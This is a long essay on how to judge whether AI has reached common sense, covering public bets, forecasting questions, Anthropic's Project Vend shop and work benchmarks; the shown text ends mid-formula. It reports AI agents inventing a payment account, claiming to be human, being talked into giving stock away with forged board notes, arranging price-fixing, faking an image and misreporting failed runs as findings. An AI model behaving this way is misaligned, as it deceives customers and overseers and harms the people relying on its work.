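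These games are old, and the internet is full of guides to them, so finishing them doesn't show that a model can learn a new one. The custom-made game in *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* is better evidence, despite its small size. It has ten rooms and three keys, and the player has to find a missing crank handle to turn a rotating room. Its creator began testing models on it in April 2026, and that August Claude Opus 5 became the first to solve it. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games from ARC Prize also suggest that models can learn new games. Together, these results suggest that AI has reached the threshold for slow or turn-based games, but it is less clear whether it has done so for games that require fast reactions.

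Cooking in any kitchen is probably the furthest from being achieved, and no robot appears to have done it in a public demonstration. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks because hardware progress is hard to predict and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Leaving them out makes the bet easier to judge, but it removes the best test on either list of whether a machine can act on everyday knowledge.

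### Metaculus's weakly general AI

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) is a question with a shorter list, which somebody has to test and announce publicly. A single unified system must do four things, which the question describes as easy for a typical college-educated person:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award in a contest for chatbots
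- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game from 1984, from the screen alone, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

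Metaculus still listed the question as open in October 2026. The median forecast was September 2027, and the middle half of the distribution ran from September 2026 to November 2029. The Decoder reports that the forecast was 2050 in early 2020 and later moved up to January 2026. AI has improved greatly since then, but by October 2026 the expected date was more than a year and a half later.

A likely explanation is that forecasters have to predict both when a system could pass the tests and when somebody will run them. A company gains little from spending weeks on a 1984 video game to settle an online forecasting question.

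Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, argued in March 2026 that only the video game criterion remained unmet. *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, but the question requires a single system. GPT-3 is also a doubtful choice because the question specifies a robust version of the schemas. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's 94.7% on WinoGrande is clearly high enough, so AI has met the criterion that bears most directly on common sense.

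*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* goes further than Mollick and says the question was settled "in spirit" in 2020, when GPT-3 and the Atari-playing program Agent57 appeared. That seems too generous, because neither program could do what the other did. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls the Turing test the hardest of the four criteria, because it is the only one in which people try to make the machine fail.

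Some of the wording would cause problems even if a company tried to meet every criterion. Any model that has read much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams, so a literal reading could disqualify every leading system. The Loebner contest has not taken place since 2019, so administrators must decide what counts as an equivalent. By December 2024, a related Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, had closed to forecasts but had not been resolved.

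A leading model of late 2026 could probably do all four tasks in substance. The question remains open mainly because of an old game and a contest that is no longer held, so its status is a poor guide to whether machines have common sense.

### Scott Alexander's image bet

In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made a narrower bet about compositionality, the ability to combine parts correctly into a whole. This bet reached a clear result. OpenAI's image model DALL-E 2 drew attractive pictures but often mixed up which object had which property. Alexander thought a few months of ordinary progress would solve most of this. A commenter called Vitor thought solving it required a genuine world model and might be as hard as building AGI.

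They bet $100 on five prompts, which asked for:

1. a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
2. a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat, as an oil painting
3. a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail, as digital art
4. a fox in lipstick, held by an astronaut in space, as a 3D render
5. a farmer with a red basketball inside a cathedral, as pixel art

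On 1 June 2025, the image model Alexander considered the best available would produce ten images for each prompt. He would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one image was "correct in every particular". If he and Vitor disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

The scenes are deliberately unusual. A model that relies on what normally goes together tends to put the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox, because lipstick is normally worn by people.

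Allowing ten tries per prompt made the bet easier for Alexander to win. Suppose a model draws each scene correctly 20% of the time. It has a 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89%, chance of at least one success in ten tries, and about a 99% chance of succeeding on at least three of the five prompts. Vitor realised soon after agreeing to the bet that ten tries made the task too easy, but he did not try to withdraw.

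Three months later, Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* declared victory. In Alexander's view, Google's Imagen had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. He admitted the robot farmer was only "sort of" a farmer, but excused this because the original bet had not asked for a robot.

Vitor did not concede, and other readers of Astral Codex Ten also objected. They said that the llama's supposed bell barely looked like one and did not hang from its tail, and that little identified the robot as a farmer. Some thought that replacing people with robots made the prompts easier. People often wear top hats and robots seldom do, so a model that followed familiar patterns would be more likely to put the hat on the cat once a robot had replaced the man. The prompt was also ambiguous, because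 in "looking at a cat wearing a top hat" the man could be the one wearing the hat.

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI, asked ten of its workers to judge the images. Nine accepted the best cat picture, but they split five to five over the best llama, and none thought any robot looked like a farmer. In a separate exercise, workers guessed the prompt from the picture, which is a clever check because someone who already knows the prompt is likely to see what they expect. In the published guesses for the basketball picture, nobody mentioned a farmer or a cathedral. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait until 2025.

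The scores rose over the next three years:

| Images from | Model | Prompts correct | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, then 1 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander and Gwern |

The January 2024 result surprised forecasters. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a 90% forecast that a model would win in 2023 "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". Chen ran the Surge AI evaluations, so forecasters had to predict his standards as well as the technology. Chen (2024) reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that nine of the ten cat pictures passed and that none of the llama pictures had a bell near the tail. Two astronaut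 pictures came close. In one, the fox wore lipstick but floated in front of the astronaut, who was supposed to be holding it.

Honest judges also disagreed about Imagen 3. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave the model four out of five, one more than Alexander did.

In June 2025, GPT-4o got all five right on the first try, which made such disagreements irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won. The basketball looked a little orange, but Gwern accepted it as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

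In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the result but not the conclusion that AI had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. He asked GPT-4o to draw a stage with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and two other odd characters, and the model failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Alexander's own post includes a failure on a more complicated fox prompt.

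Marcus is right that five familiar prompts can't establish mastery, but memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because he also found GPT-4o markedly better than DALL-E 2 on new prompts. One of these asked for a nightclub scene in which a scientist held a frisbee with a basketball balanced on it. Vitor was wrong about how hard these scenes would be, but the larger argument about understanding continued.

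### Five ways to settle a dispute

The simplest method is to rely on the parties' honour, as Hanson first suggested to Chace. When the result is close, however, even a sincere person tends to read the evidence in their own favour, as Alexander's early claim illustrates. He published the pictures, so other people could correct him, but the mistake would have been much harder to catch if the evidence had been private.

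A named judge can respond to things nobody foresaw, such as the yellow tint in GPT-4o's picture. But judges can have ties to one side, as David Wood now has to Chace, and they can become unavailable. Alexander tried to reach Chen about the December 2024 images and got no answer. Chen's absence did little harm only because the bet had another judge and a fixed end date.

Panels reduce the influence of one person's quirks, although an even number of judges can split evenly, as Surge AI's workers did over the llama. The panel for Marcus and Brundage's bet may consult anyone, take months to decide, and count a task as feasible even if nobody has attempted it, provided it would take no more than about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. However, the two men have to agree on the judges, and the published terms don't name any. Agreeing may get harder the longer they wait, because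 it will become easier to guess how each candidate would rule.

The administrators of a forecasting platform usually have no stake in the answer and can settle thousands of questions by the same procedure, but they tend to follow a question's wording at the expense of its purpose. *Mantic Monday* describes a market on the prediction site Kalshi about how many people had watched the Oscars. The rules relied on figures from a major news source. The *New York Times* published a preliminary figure that night and a higher one the next day. *Mantic Monday* reports that Kalshi used the first figure, although it was wrong.

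Polymarket, another prediction site, lets the holders of a cryptocurrency vote on disputed results. Voters on the losing side forfeit money, so each has a reason to vote the way they expect others to vote. This usually favours the truth. But in a market on whether Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal with the United States, traders who stood to gain pushed the vote towards a false YES. A Polymarket employee recommended NO two minutes before voting ended, then switched to YES because it was too late to change the result.

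On Manifold, the creator of a market normally decides its outcome, which becomes a problem if the creator leaves. After the creator of *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, traders had to discuss whether to copy the result of another market.

Automatic scoring avoids arguments about a judge's taste, but people still have to choose the test and the setup. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 varied so much with the setup that the choice of setup could decide a bet on whether it would pass 90%. Anthony Cohn writes in the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* that a score close to the human level may hide a large difference in ability. His example is a speech-recognition system that scores within a few percentage points of people on a test but can't understand speech in arbitrary contexts.

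### Writing better criteria

These cases suggest several rules for anyone writing resolution criteria:

1. State the purpose in one sentence, and let the judge follow it when the literal wording would defeat it. This would have allowed Kalshi to use the correct Oscar figure. It also gives the judge more power, so both sides need to trust them.
2. Give each ability its own criterion. Planned Obsolescence had forecast whether AI could write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. AI then solved more than a dozen open problems, but several people doubted that it could explain its results well enough to write the paper. The forecast had combined two abilities, and only one had clearly arrived.
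3. Say whether someone must have done the task or whether it only has to be feasible. Planned Obsolescence could not decide whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, because every necessary ability seemed to exist but there was no documented case.
4. State how many attempts the system gets and how many must succeed.
5. Describe the type of problem publicly, but have the judges write the actual problems after the system's training has ended.
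6. Try the problems on people first. This exposes ambiguities such as the cat's top hat, and it also provides a human baseline.
7. Where possible, don't tell the judges which answers came from the machine or what the machine was supposed to produce.
8. Set a deadline for the verdict, and name a substitute for the judge and for any test that might disappear.

Even under careful rules, the choice of tasks can favour machines. Planned Obsolescence notes that it picked its milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. A threshold for common sense should therefore include some tasks that are hard to specify, such as the birthday party, even though they are harder to judge.

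A criterion for Marcus's film task that follows these rules might work like this. Three judges choose ten films that came out after the system's training ended, and write twenty questions about each film, covering its plot and what its characters want, believe and feel. Twenty-five adults watch each film once and answer the questions, and the judges remove any that prove ambiguous. Another twenty-five adults answer the remaining questions to set the human baseline. The system gets one attempt at each question, and the judges mark all the answers without knowing whose they are. The system passes if it scores at least as well as the median adult and misses no more of the easiest questions than a typical adult does. The judges have six months to reach a verdict.

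If each session lasted two and a half hours and viewers earned $15 an hour, their pay alone would come to about $19,000, almost as much as Brundage bet on all ten tasks.

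## How much common sense paid work needs

The tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet are deliberately hard, and a machine could earn money long before it could perform eight of them. In 2016, a commenter on Hanson's review asked whether rudimentary common sense might be enough for AI to change the economy. Shopkeeping is a good test of this because a shopkeeper mostly needs everyday knowledge of prices, stock and people.

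### A shop run by a Claude model

In spring 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and used the messaging service Slack to deal with customers, who were Anthropic employees. It could also search the web, keep notes and send emails. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, acted as the wholesaler and charged an hourly fee to restock the shelves. Claudius had instructions to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

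Claudius did some of the job well. It quickly found two suppliers when someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and it refused orders for harmful items. But the shop lost money. Anthropic published a graph of its net worth but didn't state the total loss. The steepest drop came from tungsten cubes, which one employee had requested as a joke and others then wanted. Claudius quoted prices without researching them and offered the cubes for less than it had paid.

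A human shopkeeper would probably not have made some of the other errors. A customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were about 99% of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but offered them again within days. It also claimed to be human for a night and a morning, and promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

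Anthropic had no human run the shop under the same conditions, so there is no human baseline. Customers also tried to make Claudius misbehave from the start, which few shopkeepers face. But nobody was tricking it when it ignored the $100 offer. A language model in 2025 could certainly identify $100 as more than $15, but Claudius didn't use that knowledge when deciding what to do. Brachman and Levesque define common sense mainly as the ability to use knowledge in this way.

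### What the second phase changed

Anthropic's December 2025 report on the second phase of *Project Vend* describes a move to newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5) and better tools. Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item, and it had customer records, a web browser, reminders, and a way to collect payment before ordering. One of the most useful changes required Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them. Its prices went up and its delivery times got longer, but both became realistic.

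Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, so Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Cash.

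The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. People still had to stack the shelves and get the agents out of awkward situations. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius proposed sending payment demands to the thieves, although nobody had identified them. It then offered the employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole part of the company had voted for a name for the AI boss. Claudius believed him and ended up announcing that a member of staff had been elected chief executive.

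Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* did more damage when Anthropic let them test the set-ups from both phases. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), nearly 70 journalists took part and twice persuaded Claudius to cut every price to zero, the second time with forged board meeting notes. Claudius approved buying a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, gave them all away, and ended more than $1,000 in the red.

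Newer models are much less generous, at least in simulations. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a contest in which Andon Labs had several models run competing vending machines. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to sell water for at least $2.15 a bottle, then charged $2.14 itself. Claude Opus 5's sales fell to zero overnight, and it later cut its price to match. A sensible shopkeeper would know not to arrange a price-fixing deal by email. The models' only goal was to earn more than their rivals, so the contest is weak evidence about how they would treat real customers.

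### When an unreliable worker pays

Whether a machine with faults like these is worth using depends on what its mistakes cost and whether anyone catches them. Suppose a correct result is worth b, an uncaught error costs L, and the machine succeeds with probability p. If the machine costs almost nothing to run, the average gain from using its work unchecked is

pb − (1 − p)L

This is positive when

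p > L/(b + L)

If b and L are both $20, the machine has to be right more than 50% of the time to make a profit. If L is $2,000, it has to be right more than 99% of the time. A system that is profitable for labelling holiday photographs could therefore lose large sums labelling medicines, where mistakes cost more.

Now suppose that a person checks every result at a cost of c, catches every error, and throws the bad results away. The average gain is pb − c, so using the machine pays when

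p > c/b

With c = $5 and b = $20, the bar is 25%. The formula no longer includes L, so with perfect checking the machine can be useful even where an uncaught error would be disastrous.

These formulas compare using the machine with leaving the work undone. Often the alternative is a human worker, who costs w per task and makes errors at some rate e. Unchecked use of the machine is then better value as long as its error rate is below

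e + w/(b + L)

If w is $15, the machine's error rate can exceed the person's by 37.5 percentage points when L is $20, but by only about 0.7 points when L is $2,000. Anthropic makes a similar point about shopkeeping, saying that an AI doesn't have to be perfect to be adopted, only competitive with people at a lower cost.

Infante gives an example with all three options in *When Will AI Transform the Economy?* A firm can pay $18,000 to have people translate a book of 5,000 sentences. Checking a machine translation costs $6,000 even if it has no errors, and each wrong sentence that reaches readers costs $50 in lost business. In this model, machine translation with human checking saves money once the machine gets a little over 35% of sentences right. If correcting a sentence costs as much as translating it, publishing the translation unchecked becomes the cheapest option once the machine gets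 about 97.4% of sentences right, which leaves about 130 wrong sentences in the book.

Between those two points, the machine gradually makes the translators more productive. Beyond the second, the firm no longer needs them for this work, so a small improvement in accuracy has a sudden effect. Infante compares this with self-driving cars. Waymo's cars could drive demonstration routes in 2010, but the company needed about 15 more years to make them reliable enough to remove the human safety monitor.

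The economic threshold for common sense varies with the kind of task. Rudimentary common sense is enough where errors cost little or are easy to catch, but a task may need close to the full human level if its errors are expensive and hard to spot.

### Errors over many steps

Jobs with many steps need much higher reliability per step. If a machine gets each step right 99% of the time, and any error ruins the result, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. To complete all 100 steps 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

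People often make mistakes at work, but they usually notice them before they do much harm. If a machine that was 99% reliable per step caught and fixed nine out of ten of its own errors, its reliability would rise to 99.9%, and it would finish a 100-step task about 90% of the time. Noticing that something is wrong can be as valuable as making a tenth as many mistakes, and it is a large part of common sense.

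Real tasks don't follow this simple formula very closely. METR, a research group, measures the software tasks AI can complete by how long they take people. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, by the computer scientist Boaz Barak on Windows on Theory, cites METR's results for GPT-5. The model succeeded half the time on tasks of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks of 26 minutes. If errors occurred at a constant rate per minute, it would have succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 44 minutes. The model evidently fails some fairly short tasks for reasons other than length.

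### GDPval: set tasks against experts

Two benchmarks measure performance on paid work more directly. The first, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own work, and the average task takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the models' work with a human professional's without being told which was which.

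The experts rated Claude Opus 4.1, the best model of the time, as good as or better than the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. In 2026, *GPT-5.5 Raises Floor for Messy Real Work* gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 84%, though this figure comes from a second-hand summary and is less certain than the original results. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, does not include GDPval, but it reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, another test of professional work, up from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

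Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated the savings when an expert tries the model first and does the task themselves if the result is unsatisfactory. The experts who graded the work took over an hour per comparison. If checking takes one hour and doing the task takes seven, trying the model saves time on average once it succeeds more than one time in seven. At a success rate of 47.6%, the expert would average 1 + 0.524 × 7 ≈ 4.7 hours per task instead of seven. GDPval scores passed the one-in-seven threshold in 2025, but the saving depends on the expert spotting the bad results.

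However, GDPval leaves out much of the work that requires common sense. Its instructions contain all the relevant context, whereas an employee often has to work out what the boss wants, which files matter and whom to ask. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they had less context. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect models that score higher on such benchmarks to be more useful in practice, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could automate a whole job.

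### The Remote Labor Index: whole projects

The second benchmark, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), uses 240 complete freelance projects, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork. They include architectural plans, animated advertisements, video games and data analysis. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median cost was $200 (average $633). An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files and must deliver the finished work. Three human judges then decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the work and whether it is at least as good as the professional's.

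In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports updated results from July 2026: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Newer models would probably do better, but there appear to be no published scores for them.

In *Import AI 464*, Clark (2026) reported a score of 16.1% for Fable 5 that month. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects, and the score would be 14.6% if the other 22 counted as failures. The current figure matches 38 successes out of 240, so the evaluators have probably finished the rest.

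Part of the improvement came from a better test setup. Each agent had up to 24 hours, a computer with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised its work until the work was good enough or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 per project for Fable 5. An agent that spent the full amount would need to succeed on 75% of $200 projects to cover its running costs, even if checking the work were free. Most projects stayed below the limit, and the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling quickly, so cost probably won't be an obstacle for long.

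GPT-5.5 scored about 84% on one benchmark and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Its common sense was the same on both, so the difference must come from what the tests require. The Remote Labor Index has far more visual and audio work, in software that AI agents still operate poorly, and it may also require more judgement about what a client will accept. The two results show that a single score is weak evidence of whether AI can do "paid work".

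The index also complicates the argument about compounding errors. Models did no worse on projects that took people longer, and possibly slightly better. They can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. The time a project takes a person is evidently a poor guide to how many chances a model has to make a mistake.

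### Which failures are lapses of common sense

An ordinary adult would also fail most of the Remote Labor Index. Common sense isn't enough to design a ring in three dimensions or mix a soundtrack, so a low score on the index doesn't by itself show that a model lacks it. But one of the agents made an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, a mistake an ordinary adult would notice.

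Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults in the first agents' work by symptom. Poor quality affected 45.6% of deliverables, incomplete work 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files 17.6% and inconsistencies 14.8%, with some deliverables in several categories. Much of the poor quality was probably due to a lack of professional skill. Incomplete work and broken files look more like faults anyone would notice by opening the file. Between 36% and 53% of deliverables had at least one of these two faults, depending on how much they overlap. But many agents had trouble opening and inspecting files in the right programs, so these faults reflect missing tools as well as lapses of common sense.

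Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 left black squares in more than half of its PDF files. When they told it to check its work and look at the pages as images, the squares disappeared, and the share of runs in which it inspected its files rose from 15% to 97%. It had been able to check but usually hadn't. The new instructions raised its win rate against experts by only about five percentage points, so the carelessness they corrected explains only a small part of its losses.

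Project Vend's failures also had several causes. The causes in this table are a rough judgement, not Anthropic's own classification.

| Failure | Likely main cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored $100 for a $15 six-pack | common sense | newer models |
| Sold metal cubes below cost | missing information, no research | visible costs, compulsory research |
| Brought back discounts after agreeing to end them | poor memory, eagerness to please | better instructions, AI boss |
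| Invented a payment account | fabrication | payment links |
| Believed an unsupported claim about a vote | common sense about people | human intervention |
| Nearly agreed an illegal contract for onions | specialist knowledge | human intervention |

The onion contract would have fixed a price in advance for onions to be bought in January, which a 1958 American law forbids. Most human shopkeepers wouldn't have known about the law either. Several of the other problems improved with tools and procedures that a human employee would also want, so those problems are weaker evidence about common sense than the funniest anecdotes suggest.

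More recent models still have lapses of judgement. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that their own organisation, Epoch AI, does regularly. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average, but every piece of work would have needed revision or been rejected. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities, whereas an experienced researcher would have suspected the setup first.

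Nobody appears to have counted what share of failures at work are lapses of common sense. The available evidence suggests that a substantial minority are, and that missing skills, tools and context explain more. If so, a machine with perfect common sense would still fail many freelance projects, and one with only rudimentary common sense could do a good deal of office work if someone gave it the context and checked the results.

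### Whether people will have to keep checking

Some economists expect the need for human supervision to last. Econlib, an economics website, summarises the economist Joshua Gans's January 2026 model of what he calls artificial jagged intelligence. In his model, greater scale makes an AI better on average, but surprising errors remain. Users see a general quality score and can't tell whether the system is reliable on their particular task. For example, an AI might review 95% of contracts brilliantly, so that a law firm comes to trust it and misses its confident mistake about a routine clause. Econlib concludes that businesses must keep paying for oversight, and that AI will not end human jobs.

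Barak is more optimistic about reliability. METR found that the length of task models complete 80% of the time grows about as fast as the length they complete half the time, and Barak assumes that both double every six months. GPT-5 completes 26-minute tasks 80% of the time and tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes half the time. At his assumed rate, models would reach 80% on the longer tasks about 14 months later. He also suspects that the messiness of real work reduces the length of task an AI can handle by a roughly constant factor, which would delay automation without stopping it. That extrapolation may not hold for freelance projects, where length has little to do with success, but the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold in nine months.

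Gans could be right that surprising errors will never disappear but wrong about many jobs, because a task only requires an error rate below its own threshold. As AI makes fewer mistakes, it meets the threshold for more tasks. Hong and colleagues have already seen this happen with basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, so Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The same will probably happen to many other small tasks over the next few years.

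Automatic checking could speed this up, but it isn't good enough yet for complex projects. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%, so at least 65% of the projects it accepted should have failed. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that didn't match its 3D model. A checker had to open the model to see this, and AI agents are still poor at using the software this requires. Their mistakes as checkers therefore tend to overlap with their mistakes as workers, just as Seymour Cash shared Claudius's weaknesses.

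Supervision will probably last longest in jobs where other people gain from the machine's mistakes. The break-even formulas treat p as fixed, but the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporters lowered it by searching for arguments that worked. A shop whose AI handles 99.9% of honest customers correctly can still lose its stock to one person with forged board minutes. Once that person tells others how to do it, the average success rate is no longer a good guide to how the AI will perform.

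## Economic effect measured directly

A forecaster interested in jobs and income can leave common sense out of the threshold and bet directly on economic effects. When Hanson offered odds on common sense in 2016, he was also willing to bet on a "profound" impact on the job market, but he and Chace don't seem to have made a bet on jobs. "Profound" is as vague as "common sense", but Hanson referred readers to his review of *Rise of the Robots*, a book in which the software engineer Martin Ford warned that most adults would soon be unable to find work. The review describes two bets on official statistics.

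### Hanson's job-market bets

Hanson had made the bets in December 2014. He reasoned that software able to take over many more jobs would increase demand for the computers it runs on, and that automation might reduce the share of national income that goes to workers. The American government already measured both. Hanson, in *AI Boom Bet Offers*, also offered odds on how many students would graduate in computing:

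| Measure (US) | Latest figure in 2014 | Hanson loses if, by 2025, it is | Odds | Taken by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | 58% | below 40% | 12–1 | Chris Hallquist, for $100 |
| Computer and electronics hardware's share of the economy | 1.56% | above 5% | 20–1 | a Twitter user, for $50 |
| Computing and engineering's share of graduates | 7.9% | above 15% | 8–1 | nobody on record |
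| Computing graduates per year | 43,000 | above 200,000 | 10–1 | nobody on record |

On 1 January 2025 Hanson added a note saying that he had won the bet with Hallquist, who could not be found. Official statistics can settle who won a bet like this, but they don't ensure that the loser pays. The result wasn't close. Fortune (2026) reports that labour's share was 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. Hanson's note doesn't mention the hardware bet.

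The thresholds were so far from the starting figures that Hanson's win is little help in judging whether AI had moderate effects. Suppose AI had taken over work that earned a fifth of all wages, and the money had gone to the machines' owners. Labour's share would have fallen from 58% to about 46%, an enormous upheaval, but Hanson would still have won. The share could also fall for reasons other than AI. It had already dropped six points in the decade before the bet, and Hanson didn't think automation was the main cause.

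### Why demonstrations did not persuade him

Hanson criticized Chace for relying on impressive demonstrations, as he had criticized Ford in his review *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* (2015). Ford's examples included self-driving cars and IBM's *Jeopardy!* champion. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that people in the booms of the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s had relied mainly on demonstrations. He had been caught up in a similar wave in the 1980s, when he left graduate school in physics for nine years of AI research.

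If equally impressive demonstrations come before both the AI booms that fail and the one that lasts, nobody can use them to tell which kind of boom this is. That is a good argument against relying on demonstrations alone, but it is weaker in 2026, when the evidence also includes what companies pay for and whom they hire.

Hanson argues that exponential growth in computing power can produce only steady progress in automation. Computers had become dramatically cheaper for 70 years, yet by his account automation had displaced jobs at a fairly steady rate. This makes sense if the computing power needed to automate a job varies enormously, and each doubling of power makes the same share of jobs automatable. If that share is 1% and power doubles every two years, another 0.5% of jobs become automatable each year.

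The conclusion changes if many jobs are bunched together on that scale, which Hanson saw no particular reason to expect. Common sense could plausibly produce such a bunch, because many otherwise simple jobs need a worker who notices when something is wrong. A machine that acquired common sense might suddenly become able to do many of them. But jobs differ greatly in how reliable a worker has to be, which would spread the change over a longer period.

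In *This AI boom will also bust*, Hanson also roughly described what would change his mind. He thought the rate of job automation would stay within its historical range even if self-driving vehicles replaced most drivers within a few decades. For the rate to be clearly outside that range, ten more jobs as big as driving would have to be automated in the same period.

### Twenty years of job automation

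Hanson wanted a record of how fast automation had displaced jobs in the past, and he later helped produce something close to one. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. They checked whether the overall level of automation had changed, whether different jobs had become the most automated, and whether automation predicted changes in pay or employment.

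They found no sign of an automation revolution. The average reported level of automation did not change significantly, and neither did the features that best predicted it. Twenty-five features explained over half of the variation between jobs, and the strongest was whether equipment sets the pace of the work. On average, pay and employment did not rise or fall in jobs that became more automated. A Bureau of Labor Statistics article that followed the occupations most often cited as at risk also found little support for a general acceleration of job loss.

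The main weakness, which Hanson acknowledges in *Automation*, is that experts' standards may have drifted. If an expert in 1999 called a job highly automated because it used a spreadsheet, and an expert in 2019 took spreadsheets for granted, automation could have increased greatly without changing the ratings. The data also contain fewer than two reports per job over twenty years, so they would be slow to show a sudden change.

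The study is decent evidence against claims made in the 2010s that an automation revolution had already begun, but much weaker evidence about the present. In a May 2025 addition to *No Recent Automation Revolution*, Hanson reports that, according to Scholl, five more years of data made little difference. Those years end before AI agents could do much office work.

### A bet on 15% growth

A bet made in August 2026 sets an even higher threshold. The philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Benjamin Moll negotiated it in public on X, and three other people joined them. The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person, which is output per person after inflation, rises by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the stakes:

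| Fast growth | Stake | No fast growth | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

At these odds of 4 to 1, the two sides break even if fast growth has a 20% chance. If y<sub>t</sub> is real GDP per person in quarter t, the fast-growth side needs one quarter Q in which

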